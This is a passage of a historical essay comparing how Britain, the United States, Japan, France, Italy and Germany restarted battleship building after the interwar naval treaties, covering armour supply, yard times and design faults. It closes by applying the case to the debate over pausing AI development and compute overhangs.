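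By 1939 the United States could make about 75 million tons of steel a year but only 19,380 tons of armour. That was little more than the 18,000 tons a year that British makers had promised in 1934. If armour made up a third of a 35,000-ton battleship, American makers could supply fewer than two ships a year. At that rate, the eight battleships the navy had ordered by the end of 1939 would take up the country's entire armour output for almost five years.

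The navy had another armour plant, at South Charleston, West Virginia. Congress and the navy had begun it during the First World War so that the government would not depend on private steelmakers, whom many politicians suspected of fixing prices. The plant closed in 1922 without being fully finished. Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*, describes how the government kept it as a threat to private contractors and a reserve for war. Local property dealers and some members of Congress wanted the navy to sell it.

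In June 1939 the navy arranged for Carnegie-Illinois to run the South Charleston plant, which had the largest forging press in the country. Repairs were complete by July 1940 and cost $1,355,000. Keeping the plant proved worthwhile, because the navy could hardly have built a similar one from nothing so cheaply or quickly. South Charleston depended on other plants for steel, generally Homestead, and then forged, hardened and machined it. By 1944 the site, which also included a gun plant, employed 7,400 people, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia.

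The private firms were reluctant to expand because presses for thick armour would be nearly worthless to them after the emergency. The profit limits in the Vinson-Trammell Act made them more reluctant, as did the Treasury, which expected firms to spread the cost of machinery over its normal working life even if they needed it for only one contract. Rear Admiral William Furlong, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, spent more than two years trying to change these rules. The Treasury partly gave way in 1939, and in October 1940 Congress let firms write off new defence plant over five years.

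Sir James Lithgow had demanded similar protection before he expanded Beardmore in Britain.

The new rules and a great deal of government money produced a much larger industry.

| American armour plant | Tons a month before the main wartime expansion | Tons a month afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Homestead and South Charleston | 1,050 | 6,700 |
| Midvale | 1,200 | 4,500 |
| Bethlehem | 1,800 | 4,500 |
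| Total | 4,050 | 15,700 |

The expanded plants could make nearly ten times as much armour as the country could make in 1939. Quality took longer to recover. The first 17-inch plates, delivered in 1941, fell below the navy's standard, and for a time about 15 per cent of the armour failed when the navy tested it. The navy considered using a simpler kind of armour in some places, but quality gradually improved.

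*Armor* concludes that production kept pace with shipbuilding and the expected bottleneck never developed, though the navy was judging its own work. The navy eased demand in May 1942 by suspending seven of the battleships it had ordered, which would have needed enormous quantities of plate. Still, no shortage of armour seems to have delayed the first American battleships as badly as late guns and mountings delayed the British ones.

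### Building *North Carolina* and *Washington*

The Brooklyn yard laid the keel of *North Carolina* on 27 October 1937 and launched her on 13 June 1940, and she entered service on 9 April 1941, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*. She took 41 months to build. Battleship North Carolina, the museum that now runs the ship, says in *USS North Carolina Commission Day April 9 1941* that the yard finished her four months early. The Philadelphia Navy Yard began her sister *Washington* in June 1938, and she entered service 35 months later, in May 1941.

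The work started slowly. Brooklyn had 7,850 workers at the end of 1937 but averaged fewer than 6,900 in 1938, when the yard was short of material and preparing its slipways for larger ships. In February 1938 a delegation of workers complained that private contractors were delivering battleship materials up to seven months late. The workers were trying to prevent layoffs and had a reason to blame the contractors, but *Preparing For War, 1937-1941, Part 1* also lists late deliveries among the causes.

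Accounts differ on whether Brooklyn had room for *North Carolina*. Battleship North Carolina says the yard had to lengthen and strengthen the slipway before work began. The yard's history says the existing slipways could take her and that the extensions were for the 45,000-ton battleships that followed. The second account is more detailed and dates the later work, so it is probably right. Unskilled relief workers did much of the later work.

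Designing a battleship and organising its construction also took much skilled labour. In June 1938 more than 600 draughtsmen at Brooklyn were working on plans for *North Carolina*. Work on *Washington*, which contained about 25 million parts, occupied an average of about 400 engineers and draughtsmen and 2,000 other workers. The navy also built a large turret shop at Brooklyn. It already had its own gun factory in Washington, D.C., so unlike Britain it did not depend on a single private company for heavy guns and turrets.

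Brooklyn took 31 months to build *Arizona* before the United States entered the First World War, and about 37 to build *Tennessee* between 1917 and 1920. *North Carolina* took somewhat longer than these earlier battleships, which were fairly similar in size. Late materials and a more complicated ship contributed to the longer building time, and the long gap in battleship building may have too.

The private yards soon did better. New York Shipbuilding, Newport News and Fore River each began a battleship in 1939 and finished it in 29 to 34 months. None of them had completed a battleship since 1923. They benefited from the navy yards' experience and, later, from wartime urgency, but such times would be hard to explain if they had forgotten how to build large warships.

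### Japan's arsenals and favoured private yards

Japan kept its yards much busier than the United States did. It built more than twice the American tonnage between 1920 and 1932 and also rebuilt its old battleships. The navy owned arsenals at Yokosuka, Kure and Sasebo. It also owned a smaller works at Maizuru, which it downgraded after the Washington Treaty and made a full arsenal again in 1936.

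The navy also gave regular work to Mitsubishi at Nagasaki and Kawasaki at Kobe, the two private yards that had built capital ships before the treaty. They built twelve of the eighteen heavy cruisers that Japan began between 1922 and 1935, and the Yokosuka and Kure arsenals built the other six. Each of the four yards built one ship in each of the three four-ship classes, Myoko, Takao and Mogami. Repeating work at four yards cost the navy more, but all four kept the men and equipment to build large warships.

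Japanese yards suffered during the slump, but the navy did not leave its main private builders to find other customers entirely on their own. When a banking crisis nearly bankrupted Kawasaki in 1927, the navy intervened so that work on naval ships could continue. From 1932 the government also paid shipowners to scrap old merchant ships and order new ones.

Reconstruction especially helped keep heavy equipment in use. Kure's armour and gun shops got some work from thickening decks and from altering turrets so that the guns could fire farther. Most British and American armour makers lacked this kind of work.

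Japan also had time to prepare for the end of the holiday. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Treaty, and its designers were already working on *Yamato*. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice as much as a treaty battleship, so Japan still needed new shipyard facilities.

Kure deepened its building dock by about a metre and installed heavier cranes. Mitsubishi strengthened a slipway at Nagasaki for the second ship, *Musashi*, and obtained a floating crane that could lift 350 tons. Yokosuka dug a huge new dock, in which it later built the third hull, *Shinano*, as an aircraft carrier.

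Guns and armour required more unusual equipment. Kure bought a giant lathe from Germany to machine the 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever fitted to a battleship. It also made the turrets for both ships, each weighing about 2,500 tons, as much as a large destroyer. The navy had to build a special transport, *Kashino*, to carry the guns and turret parts to Nagasaki.

Kure also made most of the armour, including plates about 26 inches thick for the turret fronts. To save time and money, its engineers skipped the slow process, used by most other navies, of adding extra carbon to the plate's surface before hardening it. They also replaced some of the nickel in thinner armour with copper, because Japan had little nickel.

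The Kure naval arsenal began *Yamato* in November 1937, and the navy commissioned her 49 months later, in December 1941. *Musashi* took 52 months. Kure had built *Nagato*, which was little more than half the size of *Yamato*, in 39 months between 1917 and 1920. Although *Yamato* took longer, the arsenal added weight to her faster than it had to *Nagato* before the halt.

This expansion was very hard for foreigners to see. According to *Preparing For War, 1937-1941, Part 1*, the US Navy listed Japan in mid-1938 as having only 68,000 tons of warships under construction or approved, because Japan refused to supply figures. *Yamato* alone was almost that large, and *Musashi* and two large carriers were also on the slipways.

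### The early restart in France and Italy

France laid down *Dunkerque* in December 1932, almost nineteen years after it had last started a battleship. Italy began *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* in October 1934, after a gap of more than nineteen years. These were the longest gaps among the five powers.

The First World War had stopped construction of earlier French and Italian battleships. In the 1920s both governments were short of money and preferred cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France then ordered the battleship *Dunkerque*, largely because Germany had begun *Deutschland*, a small armoured ship with 11-inch guns that could outrun most battleships. Italy responded to *Dunkerque* by ordering two much larger ships.

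French naval construction had continued in the meantime. The state arsenal at Brest built six of the country's seven 10,000-ton cruisers between the wars. The private Penhoët yard at Saint-Nazaire built the liner *Normandie*, which was longer than any battleship of the time. But there had been no comparable orders for thick armour and large turrets, and some naval docks were too short.

*Dunkerque* was 215 metres long, but the dock at Brest was only about 200. The arsenal therefore built most of the hull there, floated it out and attached the last 17 metres of the bow in another dock. She entered service in May 1937, after 52 months. *Richelieu* was longer still, so Brest had to build sections of both the bow and the stern separately.

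*Dunkerque* and her sister *Strasbourg* used 53,000 of the 70,000 tons that France could start before 1937. France exceeded that allowance when it began the 35,000-ton *Richelieu* in October 1935, more than a year before the holiday ended. France had a new reason to hurry because Britain had agreed in June 1935 to let Germany build a larger navy.

Strikes in 1936 and a shorter working week slowed French yards, and armour and turrets for the larger ships arrived late. *Richelieu* was barely complete when she left Brest to escape the German army in June 1940. Her sister *Jean Bart* left Saint-Nazaire the next day with only one of her two main turrets in place. The Saint-Nazaire yard had built her in a new dock designed for the purpose, because its largest slipway was intended for liners.

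Italy had yards suited to building its new battleships. Ansaldo's yard near Genoa had recently built the 51,000-ton liner *Rex*, and the Trieste yard chosen to build *Vittorio Veneto* had built *Conte di Savoia*, a liner almost as large. From 1933 a state holding company, IRI, rescued Italy's failing banks and acquired their shares in many shipyards and steelworks. This kept important firms open when private owners might have closed them.

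Armour and heavy guns were harder to supply. Italy began rebuilding two old battleships in 1933 and another two in 1937, giving them new engines, more armour and enlarged guns. This work gave specialist factories practice but competed with the new ships for materials and skilled labour. Italy also depended heavily on imported coal and metals, and other countries restricted its trade after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

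*Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* each took about 66 months from keel laying to commissioning. Italian shipbuilding had also been slow before the treaty. Two battleships that Italy began in 1910 had taken about 47 and 56 months, partly because their guns and armour were late. The interwar gap may have made an existing weakness worse.

### Comparing the five countries

The table measures each gap from the last capital ship a country began before the pause, even if it never finished that ship. The building times are for the first ships after the restart, except in the British row, which covers all five ships of the first class.

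| Country | Years between keels | Plant kept or lost | Main bottleneck | Months from keel to commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14 (1922–1937) | Many yards kept; armour makers merged from five to three; one turret maker left | Gun mountings | 45 to 63 |
| United States | 16 (1921–1937) | Navy yards and three large private yards kept; Cramp closed; state armour plant idle | Armour | 41 and 35 |
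| Japan | 16 (1921–1937) | Arsenals and two main private yards kept, then enlarged | Armour and turrets, mostly from Kure | 49 and 52 |
| France | Almost 19 (1914–1932) | State and private yards kept; little practice with battleship armour or turrets | Dock length, then armour, turrets and labour | 52 |
| Italy | 19 (1915–1934) | Large yards kept with state help | Armour, guns and materials | 66 and 66 |

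The countries with the longest gaps built slowly, but the treaties did not cause most of the French and Italian delay in restarting. Both countries had less money and industry than the United States, and Italy had built slowly before the gap. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effects of these differences.

The difference between Britain and the United States is also a poor measure of skill. Britain began five ships within seven months and was at war for more than a year before the first was ready. The United States began two ships eight months apart and completed both before it entered the war. If Britain had started only two, its one turret maker might have kept up much better.

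Commissioning dates can also be a poor guide to when a ship was finished. The British navy commissioned its first two ships before their builders had fully finished them, and both American ships needed months of further work and trials after commissioning. *Yamato* was much larger than the others, so her 49 months represent more tonnage built per month than *Dunkerque*'s 52.

Comparing each country with its own past is fairer. *King George V* took less time than *Nelson*, while *North Carolina* took four months longer than *Tennessee*. Kure needed ten more months for *Yamato* than for *Nagato*, but *Yamato* was nearly twice the size. These changes are too small to suggest that the main yards had lost the ability to build battleships, though before 1918 all five countries had built some battleships faster than their first new ones.

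Cruisers and liners kept hull builders and engine makers in practice in all five countries. The capacity to make armour and turrets was harder to preserve, but governments that owned some of the plant could keep it even when it made no profit. Japan gave its plant regular work, whereas the United States left South Charleston idle for seventeen years and then repaired it in about one. The South Charleston plant was easier to restore than the knowledge of how to make thick armour, which American firms were still recovering in 1941.

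## What the first new battleships show about design knowledge

The main shipyards could still build battleships when the holiday ended, but this doesn't show that designers had kept their knowledge. The ships laid down from 1932 are a separate test of that. If design knowledge had decayed, these ships would likely be no better for their size than those of 1921, or would have faults that earlier designers had known how to avoid. A fault in an untried feature is much weaker evidence of decay.

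### *Colorado* and *North Carolina* compared

The three ships of the Colorado class were the last battleships the United States finished before the long gap. The navy completed their design in 1916, 21 years before it began building *North Carolina*.

| | Colorado class | *North Carolina* |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 32,600 tons | 35,000 tons declared, about 36,600 in fact |
| Length | 624 feet | 729 feet |
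| Engine power | 28,900 horsepower | 121,000 horsepower |
| Speed | 21 knots | 27–28 knots |
| Heavy guns | Eight 16-inch, in four turrets | Nine 16-inch, in three turrets |
| Side belt | Up to 13.5 inches, vertical | 12 inches, sloped at 15 degrees |
| Main armoured deck | Up to 3.5 inches | About 5 inches |
| Turret fronts | 18 inches | 16 inches |
| Guns for use against ships only | Twelve 5-inch | None |
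| Guns for use against aircraft | Eight 3-inch | Twenty 5-inch (also for use against ships), sixteen 1.1-inch and eighteen machine guns, as planned |

*North Carolina* was about 12 per cent heavier than *Colorado*, which accounts for a little of the improvement. It was also about a third faster, which took more than four times the power. By the rough rule that power rises with the cube of speed, it would have needed only about 2.4 times. The rule underestimates the power needed at higher speeds because a growing share goes into making waves, although a longer hull reduces this effect.

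New high-pressure, high-temperature steam plants made the extra power practical. Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019) explains that they let the designers fit much more power into a given space. At the weight per horsepower in the illustrative budget for *Nelson*, machinery producing 121,000 horsepower would have weighed about 6,700 tons, nearly a fifth of the ship's weight.

American admirals also chose how fast their battleships would be. They had long preferred a slow, heavily protected battle line, but this time they wanted a faster ship to deal with Japan's Kongo class, and they expected to return to about 23 knots afterwards. American engineers already knew how to make a large ship fast, having designed 180,000-horsepower battlecruisers before the treaty. The new machinery let them make a much smaller ship fast while also giving it thick armour.

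*North Carolina*'s thinner belt gave up little protection. A shell falling at 15 degrees has to pass through about 14 inches of steel to penetrate *Colorado*'s vertical 13.5-inch belt. *North Carolina*'s belt leaned outwards at the top, so the same shell would have hit it at 30 degrees from the perpendicular and also had to pass through about 14 inches. A sloped belt has to be slightly taller to cover the same height of hull, but this one still weighed about 8 per cent less. The British had already sloped the belt in *Nelson*, so this was a design choice that needed no new material.

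The thicker deck was also a choice, and it must have added more than 1,000 tons. The navy had concluded after the 1924 tests on the unfinished *Washington* that its battleships' deck armour was inadequate.

Firepower increased by more than the number of guns did. *Colorado* originally fired shells of about 2,110 pounds and *North Carolina* fired shells of 2,700 pounds, so a full salvo weighed 44 per cent more. Using three turrets instead of four also shortened the length of hull that needed the thickest armour. The new 5-inch guns could fire at ships or aircraft, so one set replaced separate sets for each. The lighter anti-aircraft guns were soon inadequate, and Navypedia lists forty 20-millimetre guns that the navy added in March and April 1942, about a year after the ship entered service.

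The gain in speed required both the engines and the decision to build a faster ship, so it can't be divided between them. The same is true of the anti-aircraft guns, since designers in 1916 had neither a good dual-purpose gun nor much reason to ask for one. Part of the weight saving came from accounting, because the navy left some of the ammunition out of the treaty displacement but reserved space to carry it in wartime.

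Comparing *North Carolina* with a ship as old as *Colorado* also exaggerates how much battleships improved during the holiday. *Nelson*, designed in 1922, is a fairer comparison. Like *North Carolina*, *Nelson* had nine 16-inch guns and a sloped belt, but its belt was 2 inches thicker and it weighed about 2,600 tons less. *North Carolina*'s main advantages were four or five knots of speed and far better anti-aircraft guns. Most of the improvement during the holiday therefore seems to have come from machinery and guns that engineers had developed for other ships.

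The Americans drew 35 sketch designs in a process that the naval historian Norman Friedman, quoted in Naval Gazing, calls "lengthy and erratic". The delays came mostly from the admirals, rather than from designers being out of practice. The General Board nearly accepted a 27-knot ship with twelve 14-inch guns, then decided that it was too slow to work with carriers and too lightly armoured for the battle line. The board asked for 30 knots, which would have meant one fewer gun and a belt of only 10.1 inches. Removing another gun would have allowed a belt 3.4 inches thicker. Admiral Joseph Reeves, who had commanded *Langley*, then persuaded the acting Secretary of the Navy to return to something close to the earlier design. The designers seem to have known quite precisely how each change would affect speed, guns and armour.

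The last change left the ship's armour too weak for its guns. According to Naval Gazing, the navy replaced the planned 14-inch guns with 16-inch ones in November 1937, the month after the keel was laid. The armour had been designed to keep out 14-inch shells, and there was no weight left to thicken it. Treaty politics caused this weakness, because Roosevelt had not wanted to be seen abandoning the 14-inch limit before an election.

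### British gun mountings in May 1941

*Prince of Wales* fought *Bismarck* in the Denmark Strait on 24 May 1941, about two months after her builders finished her. Vickers-Armstrong technicians were still aboard, working on her turrets. One gun in the front turret fired only in the first salvo, and others missed salvoes as parts of the loading machinery failed. As the ship turned away, a shell slid out of place and jammed the ring that carried shells around the base of the rear turret, putting all four of its guns out of action. She had fired 55 of a possible 74 shells. Her crew had the rear turret working again within about two and a half hours.

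*King George V* had been in service longer but did little better when she and *Rodney* fought *Bismarck* on 27 May. She fired well for about half an hour, but then a jam between the fixed and turning parts of the front turret stopped all four of its guns for some thirty minutes. Other breakdowns and drill errors stopped more guns for shorter periods.

The mountings were extremely complicated. After Jutland, where several British ships had blown up, designers added locks and flash-tight doors between the guns and the magazines. Each step of loading could begin only when the previous one was complete, so one badly adjusted part could stop a gun. Some moving parts also had too little clearance to allow for the bending of the ship and the turret. Engineers enlarged clearances and altered fittings, and crews became more practised, but the problem lasted for years. When *Duke of York* fought *Scharnhorst*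 in December 1943, she still fired less than 70 per cent of the shells she could have.

Much of this trouble came from novelty, since the Royal Navy had never used a four-gun turret. Haste explains the poor state of *Prince of Wales*, but not the trouble in *Duke of York*. The treaty timetable also made things worse. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, months before Japan confirmed its refusal of the 14-inch limit. Britain therefore committed five ships to the same new mountings before anyone had used one at sea.

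Lack of practice probably mattered too. In 1912 the Admiralty ordered 15-inch guns and turrets for the *Queen Elizabeth* class before it had tested a gun, and they proved very reliable. Those turrets had only two guns and simpler safety arrangements, but the firms that made them had also been producing new heavy turrets almost every year. After the troublesome triple turrets of *Nelson* and *Rodney*, Vickers-Armstrong had no battleship turrets to design for a decade, so it could not apply the lessons. If it had built an improved version around 1930, the four-gun turret would probably have worked better. Among the new ships, the problems with this turret are the strongest example of a fault caused partly by the halt.

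### Vibration in *North Carolina*

*North Carolina* and her sister *Washington* shook badly at speeds above 23 knots on their trials. World War Photos describes the aft decks as virtually uninhabitable at first. The shaking also made the rear director, which helped aim the guns, nearly useless.

The designers had given the ships an unusual stern. The two inner propeller shafts ran through skegs, large fins that formed part of the hull and helped protect the shafts and the rear magazine from torpedoes. A Naval Historical Center photograph shows three hull models with these skegs at the navy's testing tank in Washington. Towing a model can show how easily a hull moves, but it does not reproduce the springiness of a full-sized shaft and its supports.

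British engineers had already met the same kind of vibration in an older ship. During steering trials in 1937, the couplings in *Warspite*'s new engines were damaged when her inner shafts slid rapidly backwards and forwards (Rigby, 1948, *Longitudinal Vibration of Marine Propeller Shafting*). At first the engineers blamed the wake of the outer propellers, which reached the inner ones when the ship turned. They cut the power of one outer propeller during fast turns, which reduced the movement from about 0.05 inches each way to 0.025. This worked well enough that nobody investigated further until 1943.

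The underlying cause was resonance, the effect that makes a swing go higher when someone pushes it at the right moment. Each propeller blade gives the shaft a small push as it passes through the slower water near the hull. Rigby calculated that *Warspite*'s shaft naturally vibrated about 900 times a minute. At full power the shaft turned 300 times a minute, so a three-bladed propeller pushed it 900 times a minute, matching its natural rate.

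With five blades, the pushes would reach 900 a minute at only 180 turns a minute. By the cube rule, the engines would then give only about 22 per cent of full power, so the pushes would be much weaker. In trials in a British carrier, resonance increased a thrust variation of about 3 tons to 30 tons at the critical speed and about 120 tons in a turn, roughly the propeller's whole thrust. When the navy finally tried a five-bladed propeller in the carrier *Illustrious*, the movement almost disappeared.

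The Americans also solved most of their problem by changing the propellers. *North Carolina* began with four-bladed inner propellers and three-bladed outer ones. Engineers swapped the two types, then replaced the three-bladed propellers with five-bladed ones. The rear director still needed extra bracing. Each propeller change had to be tested at sea, and the ship went in and out of New York so often that people called her the "Showboat". She left for the Pacific in June 1942, fourteen months after entering service, though training and new guns took up some of that time.

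Dreadnought Cruisers' *The North Carolina Class Battleships* (2004), a blog post, blames the treaty, arguing that extreme efforts to save weight left the hull too weak. It cites the heavy flooding after a torpedo hit the ship in 1942. The argument may be partly right, because a lighter and more flexible structure vibrates at a lower frequency, and Rigby found that even the block that passes a propeller's thrust to the hull was surprisingly springy. But *Warspite*, built before any treaty, had the same fault, and the main American remedy was to change the propellers rather than add steel. The flooding is also poor evidence of a weak hull, because the torpedo carried about 400 kilograms of explosive and, according to Navypedia, the ship's underwater protection could resist only 317.

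Lack of practice is also a weak explanation. The engineers had put even more power through each shaft in *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which they finished midway through the holiday, but those ships did not have the new skegs. They would not have learned how a 27-knot ship with skegs would behave by building more 21-knot battleships in the 1920s. The theory was still developing after the war, when the navy's model basin published McGoldrick's *Axial Vibration of Propulsion Systems of Battleships of the BB61 Through 66 Class* (1948), a study of the later Iowa class.

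### The weak joint in *Yamato*

*Yamato*'s weakness came from a lesson the Japanese had learned during the holiday. Tests on *Tosa* had shown that a shell could pass under the main belt, so *Yamato*'s designers added a second belt below it. This lower belt was 200 millimetres thick at the top and tapered down to the bottom of the ship.

This worked against shells but made torpedoes more dangerous. Navy General Board explains that thin plates absorb some of the force of an underwater explosion by stretching before they tear. The lower belt was too stiff to do this, so it tended to move inwards in one piece and pass the force to its joint with the main belt. The joint was near the depth where torpedoes usually hit. Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 2* (2018) adds that the joint relied on the strength of its rivets, and that the designers had scaled up the results of their model tests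 incorrectly.

The fault showed on 25 December 1943, when the American submarine *Skate* torpedoed *Yamato* near the rear turret. The joint failed, a bulkhead behind it was holed, and a magazine flooded. *Yamato* took on about 3,000 tons of water, far more than its designers had expected, according to Back to Normandy's *On Sat. 25 Dec 1943 American submarine USS Skate ambushed Yamato*.

Repairs to *Yamato* began at Kure in January 1944. According to Back to Normandy's *On Sun. 16 Jan 1944 Yamato arrived at Kure, Japan*, engineers proposed a sloping plate along the whole protected length of the ship, but the yard fitted it only in the damaged area. The fault was therefore never properly fixed. *Yamato* and *Musashi* were sunk within sixteen months.

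Naval Gazing goes too far in blaming the joint for the loss of both battleships, as well as that of their sister, the carrier *Shinano*. *Musashi* took about 19 torpedoes and 17 bombs, and *Yamato* about 10 torpedoes and 7 bombs. Navy General Board doubts that any other battleship would have survived such attacks. *Shinano* is stronger evidence against the joint because she sank after four torpedoes, but she had gone to sea with unfinished watertight compartments and an inexperienced crew.

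Treaty limits cannot have caused the fault, because Japan designed *Yamato* without them. Lack of practice is also an unconvincing explanation, because Japanese designers had worked steadily on cruisers and reconstructions, and battleships built in the 1920s would probably not have revealed the weakness unless someone had exploded a large charge beside one. A full-sized test of the joint would have been more useful than building another class of ships.

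American designers made a similar mistake. They extended the armour belt to the bottom of the hull in the South Dakota and Iowa classes, and builders laid the ships down before anyone had tested the arrangement at full scale. When the navy tested it, the stiff armour proved dangerous there too. The navy reduced the danger by filling the outer two of the four compartments with liquid and leaving the inner two empty. France had a longer gap but gave *Richelieu* deep, effective and mostly conventional underwater protection. The faults seem more closely related to the new design idea than to the length of the gap.

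### Germany after Versailles

Germany faced a much harsher halt than the five treaty powers. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 left it with a few old battleships, limited their replacements to 10,000 tons, and banned submarines and military aircraft. German yards began no full-sized capital ship between 1916 and the mid-1930s, although they started three small armoured ships of the *Deutschland* type from 1929. German designers had no modern hulls on which to test weapons, because German crews had sunk most of their fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919 and the British had captured the battleship *Baden*, at which they fired their own trial shells.

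*Bismarck*, begun in 1936, displaced about 41,700 tons, carried eight 15-inch guns and could reach 30 knots. Critics have called her an enlarged *Baden*. Both ships had four two-gun turrets, three propellers and a main armoured deck low in the hull. In the critics' view, German designers had missed the trials and new designs of the 1920s and went back to what they had known in 1916.

The argument depends mainly on the low deck. British and American designers placed the thickest deck across the top of the belt. The Germans put it lower and sloped its edges down to the bottom of the belt, so a shell that came through the side still had to get through the slope. This protected the engines and magazines very well at short range, but it left more of the ship, including many cables, above the thick armour. *Bismarck*'s deck armour was also divided into layers. Navy General Board says *Yamato*'s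 designers put most of theirs in one thick deck because that resisted heavy shells better.

*Bismarck*'s last battle supports both sides. Her heavy guns stopped firing within about 45 minutes of the first British salvoes on 27 May 1941, but she stayed afloat for another hour, until torpedoes and her own crew's scuttling charges sank her. The loss of her guns does not prove that her layout was out of date, because the American battleship *South Dakota*, which had the newer layout, lost much of her radar and fire control to Japanese gunfire in November 1942.

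The ship's defenders reply that the low deck was a deliberate choice. German officers expected to fight in the poor visibility of the North Sea, often at short range. The designers also kept the low deck in the larger battleships they planned in 1939, when they had plenty of recent practice. If they had used it in *Bismarck* only because they were out of touch, they would probably have begun to abandon it by then.

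Other parts of the ship were modern. Her hull was largely welded, and she used steam at much higher pressure than British battleships did. Similar machinery often broke down in some German destroyers, which suggests that the navy adopted new technology too quickly rather than too slowly. Krupp, the main German armour maker, produced plate good enough for the Americans to learn from.

The critics have a better case on weight. *Bismarck* was about 5,000 tons heavier than *North Carolina* but had fewer and smaller heavy guns. Her higher speed explains only part of the extra weight. She also wasted weight by carrying separate medium guns for use against ships and aircraft. But *Yamato* had separate sets too, even though Japan's designers had been busy throughout the holiday.

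German designers probably lost something by working without trials and foreign contact, and *Bismarck* was a conservative ship in some respects. But a preference for short-range fighting explains her low deck at least as well as any loss of knowledge does. Germany's submarine designers show that a ban need not stop design work. In 1922 German shipbuilders set up an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for other countries, and its work helped Germany build its own again in 1935.

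### What lasted and what had to be relearned

General skill in ship design survived the building halt. None of the first new battleships capsized or broke apart, and *North Carolina* came out only about 5 per cent over her declared weight despite the late change of guns. Designers could also use lessons from smaller ships. Most early plans for *Yamato* combined diesel engines with steam turbines, but the Japanese gave up the diesels in 1937 because similar ones in the submarine tender *Taigei* had serious defects. Replacing faulty diesels once *Yamato* was built would have meant cutting through a deck 200 millimetres thick.

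The design offices did need some time to design the best possible 35,000-ton battleship. The Admiralty first believed it could not build a satisfactory ship of that size with 16-inch guns. According to Navy General Board, studies in 1937 and 1938 showed that it just could, with some compromises. The Americans built such ships in the South Dakota class, which they began less than two years after *North Carolina* and protected against 16-inch shells. More regular battleship work might have got them there sooner, although uncertainty about gun sizes also delayed them.

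Workshop knowledge was more easily lost, as the British mountings showed, but the evidence on armour is mixed. After the war, the Americans tested turret armour made for *Shinano*. NavWeaps reports that the steel contained many small specks of dirt and was only about as good as British plate from before the First World War. Japan had kept its armour shops busier than most, but it still made heavy plate by a process derived from one it had licensed from Vickers for *Kongo*. Occasional orders had apparently kept the process in use without leading to improvements. Krupp did better under a stricter ban, perhaps because it went on developing special steels for other customers.

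Much of what designers got wrong had not been known before the halt either. Nobody in 1921 knew how a stiff lower belt would behave when a torpedo exploded beside it, or how many light guns a battleship would need against the aircraft of 1942. Steady building might have uncovered the vibration earlier, if navies had chosen to build faster ships. It would have done much less to reveal the weaknesses that appeared only under attack, because finding those required large explosions against full-sized structures.

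## The naval halt as evidence in the debate on pausing AI

The naval treaties are a rare case of rival powers agreeing to stop building a major weapon and largely keeping to the agreement for more than a decade, so people on different sides of the debate about pausing AI development have used them as evidence. Developers first train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model until it predicts the data well. The industry calls this stage "pretraining" and the calculation it requires "compute".

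Calls for slower AI development grew in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed the same month that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) be delayed until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

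Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### The objections to a pause

The compute overhang argument assumes that chips keep improving while AI development stops. If governments banned AI development for five years and then lifted the ban, developers could immediately train models with far more compute than before, and the models' abilities might jump. Safety researchers would have had no models of intermediate strength to study, and the public would have had less time to get used to each advance.

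An overhang could also build up in training methods, because researchers could test better techniques on small models during a pause and then apply them all to the first large model afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives this as a reason not to delay training. It proposes letting companies keep training but making them wait before using a new model for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

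wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, also on LessWrong, fears erosion instead. The post argues that AI progress depends on better chips in the long run but on rising investment in the short run. A pause would break the momentum that attracts investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Restarting would then be difficult.

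These two objections partly conflict. If investors lose interest in AI, they will also buy fewer chips, and chip makers will have less reason to improve them. The overhang would then be smaller, although the chips already in data centres would remain.

A pause might also waste capacity for safety research. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built or misused AI, and a long pause would delay better versions of those tools. Some faults may appear only in more capable models, just as the weak joint in *Yamato*'s armour became obvious only when a torpedo hit the finished ship.

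Lifland (2026) gives the main reply for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He doubts that researchers could learn how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two, even with AI's help, so he thinks they need many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

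### A search for overhangs

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, looked for overhangs in other fields. He examined several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He counted only cases in which something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the stop.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little more until 1963. It then rose very quickly for two years because drivers began using jet engines developed for military aircraft. Even then the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again. Few people had much money to spend on breaking the record, so the delay may be weak evidence about a technology that governments and large companies badly want.

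Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing in general improved during those years, and foreign producers never stopped, so legal alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper when the ban ended. He could not find good cost figures, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

He suggested that overhangs are rare because governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, while investors and skilled people move elsewhere. The input may also improve more slowly if its suppliers lose an important customer. He concluded that AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old speed, or a slower one, than to jump ahead.

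The battleship halt fits these explanations fairly well. The powers extended it in 1930, as Heninger's first reason would predict, though they later let it end completely. Armour, which had few other buyers, improved much less than engines, which had many. AI chips fall between the two, since some are useful for graphics or scientific computing but others have little use outside AI.

### The argument over aircraft carriers

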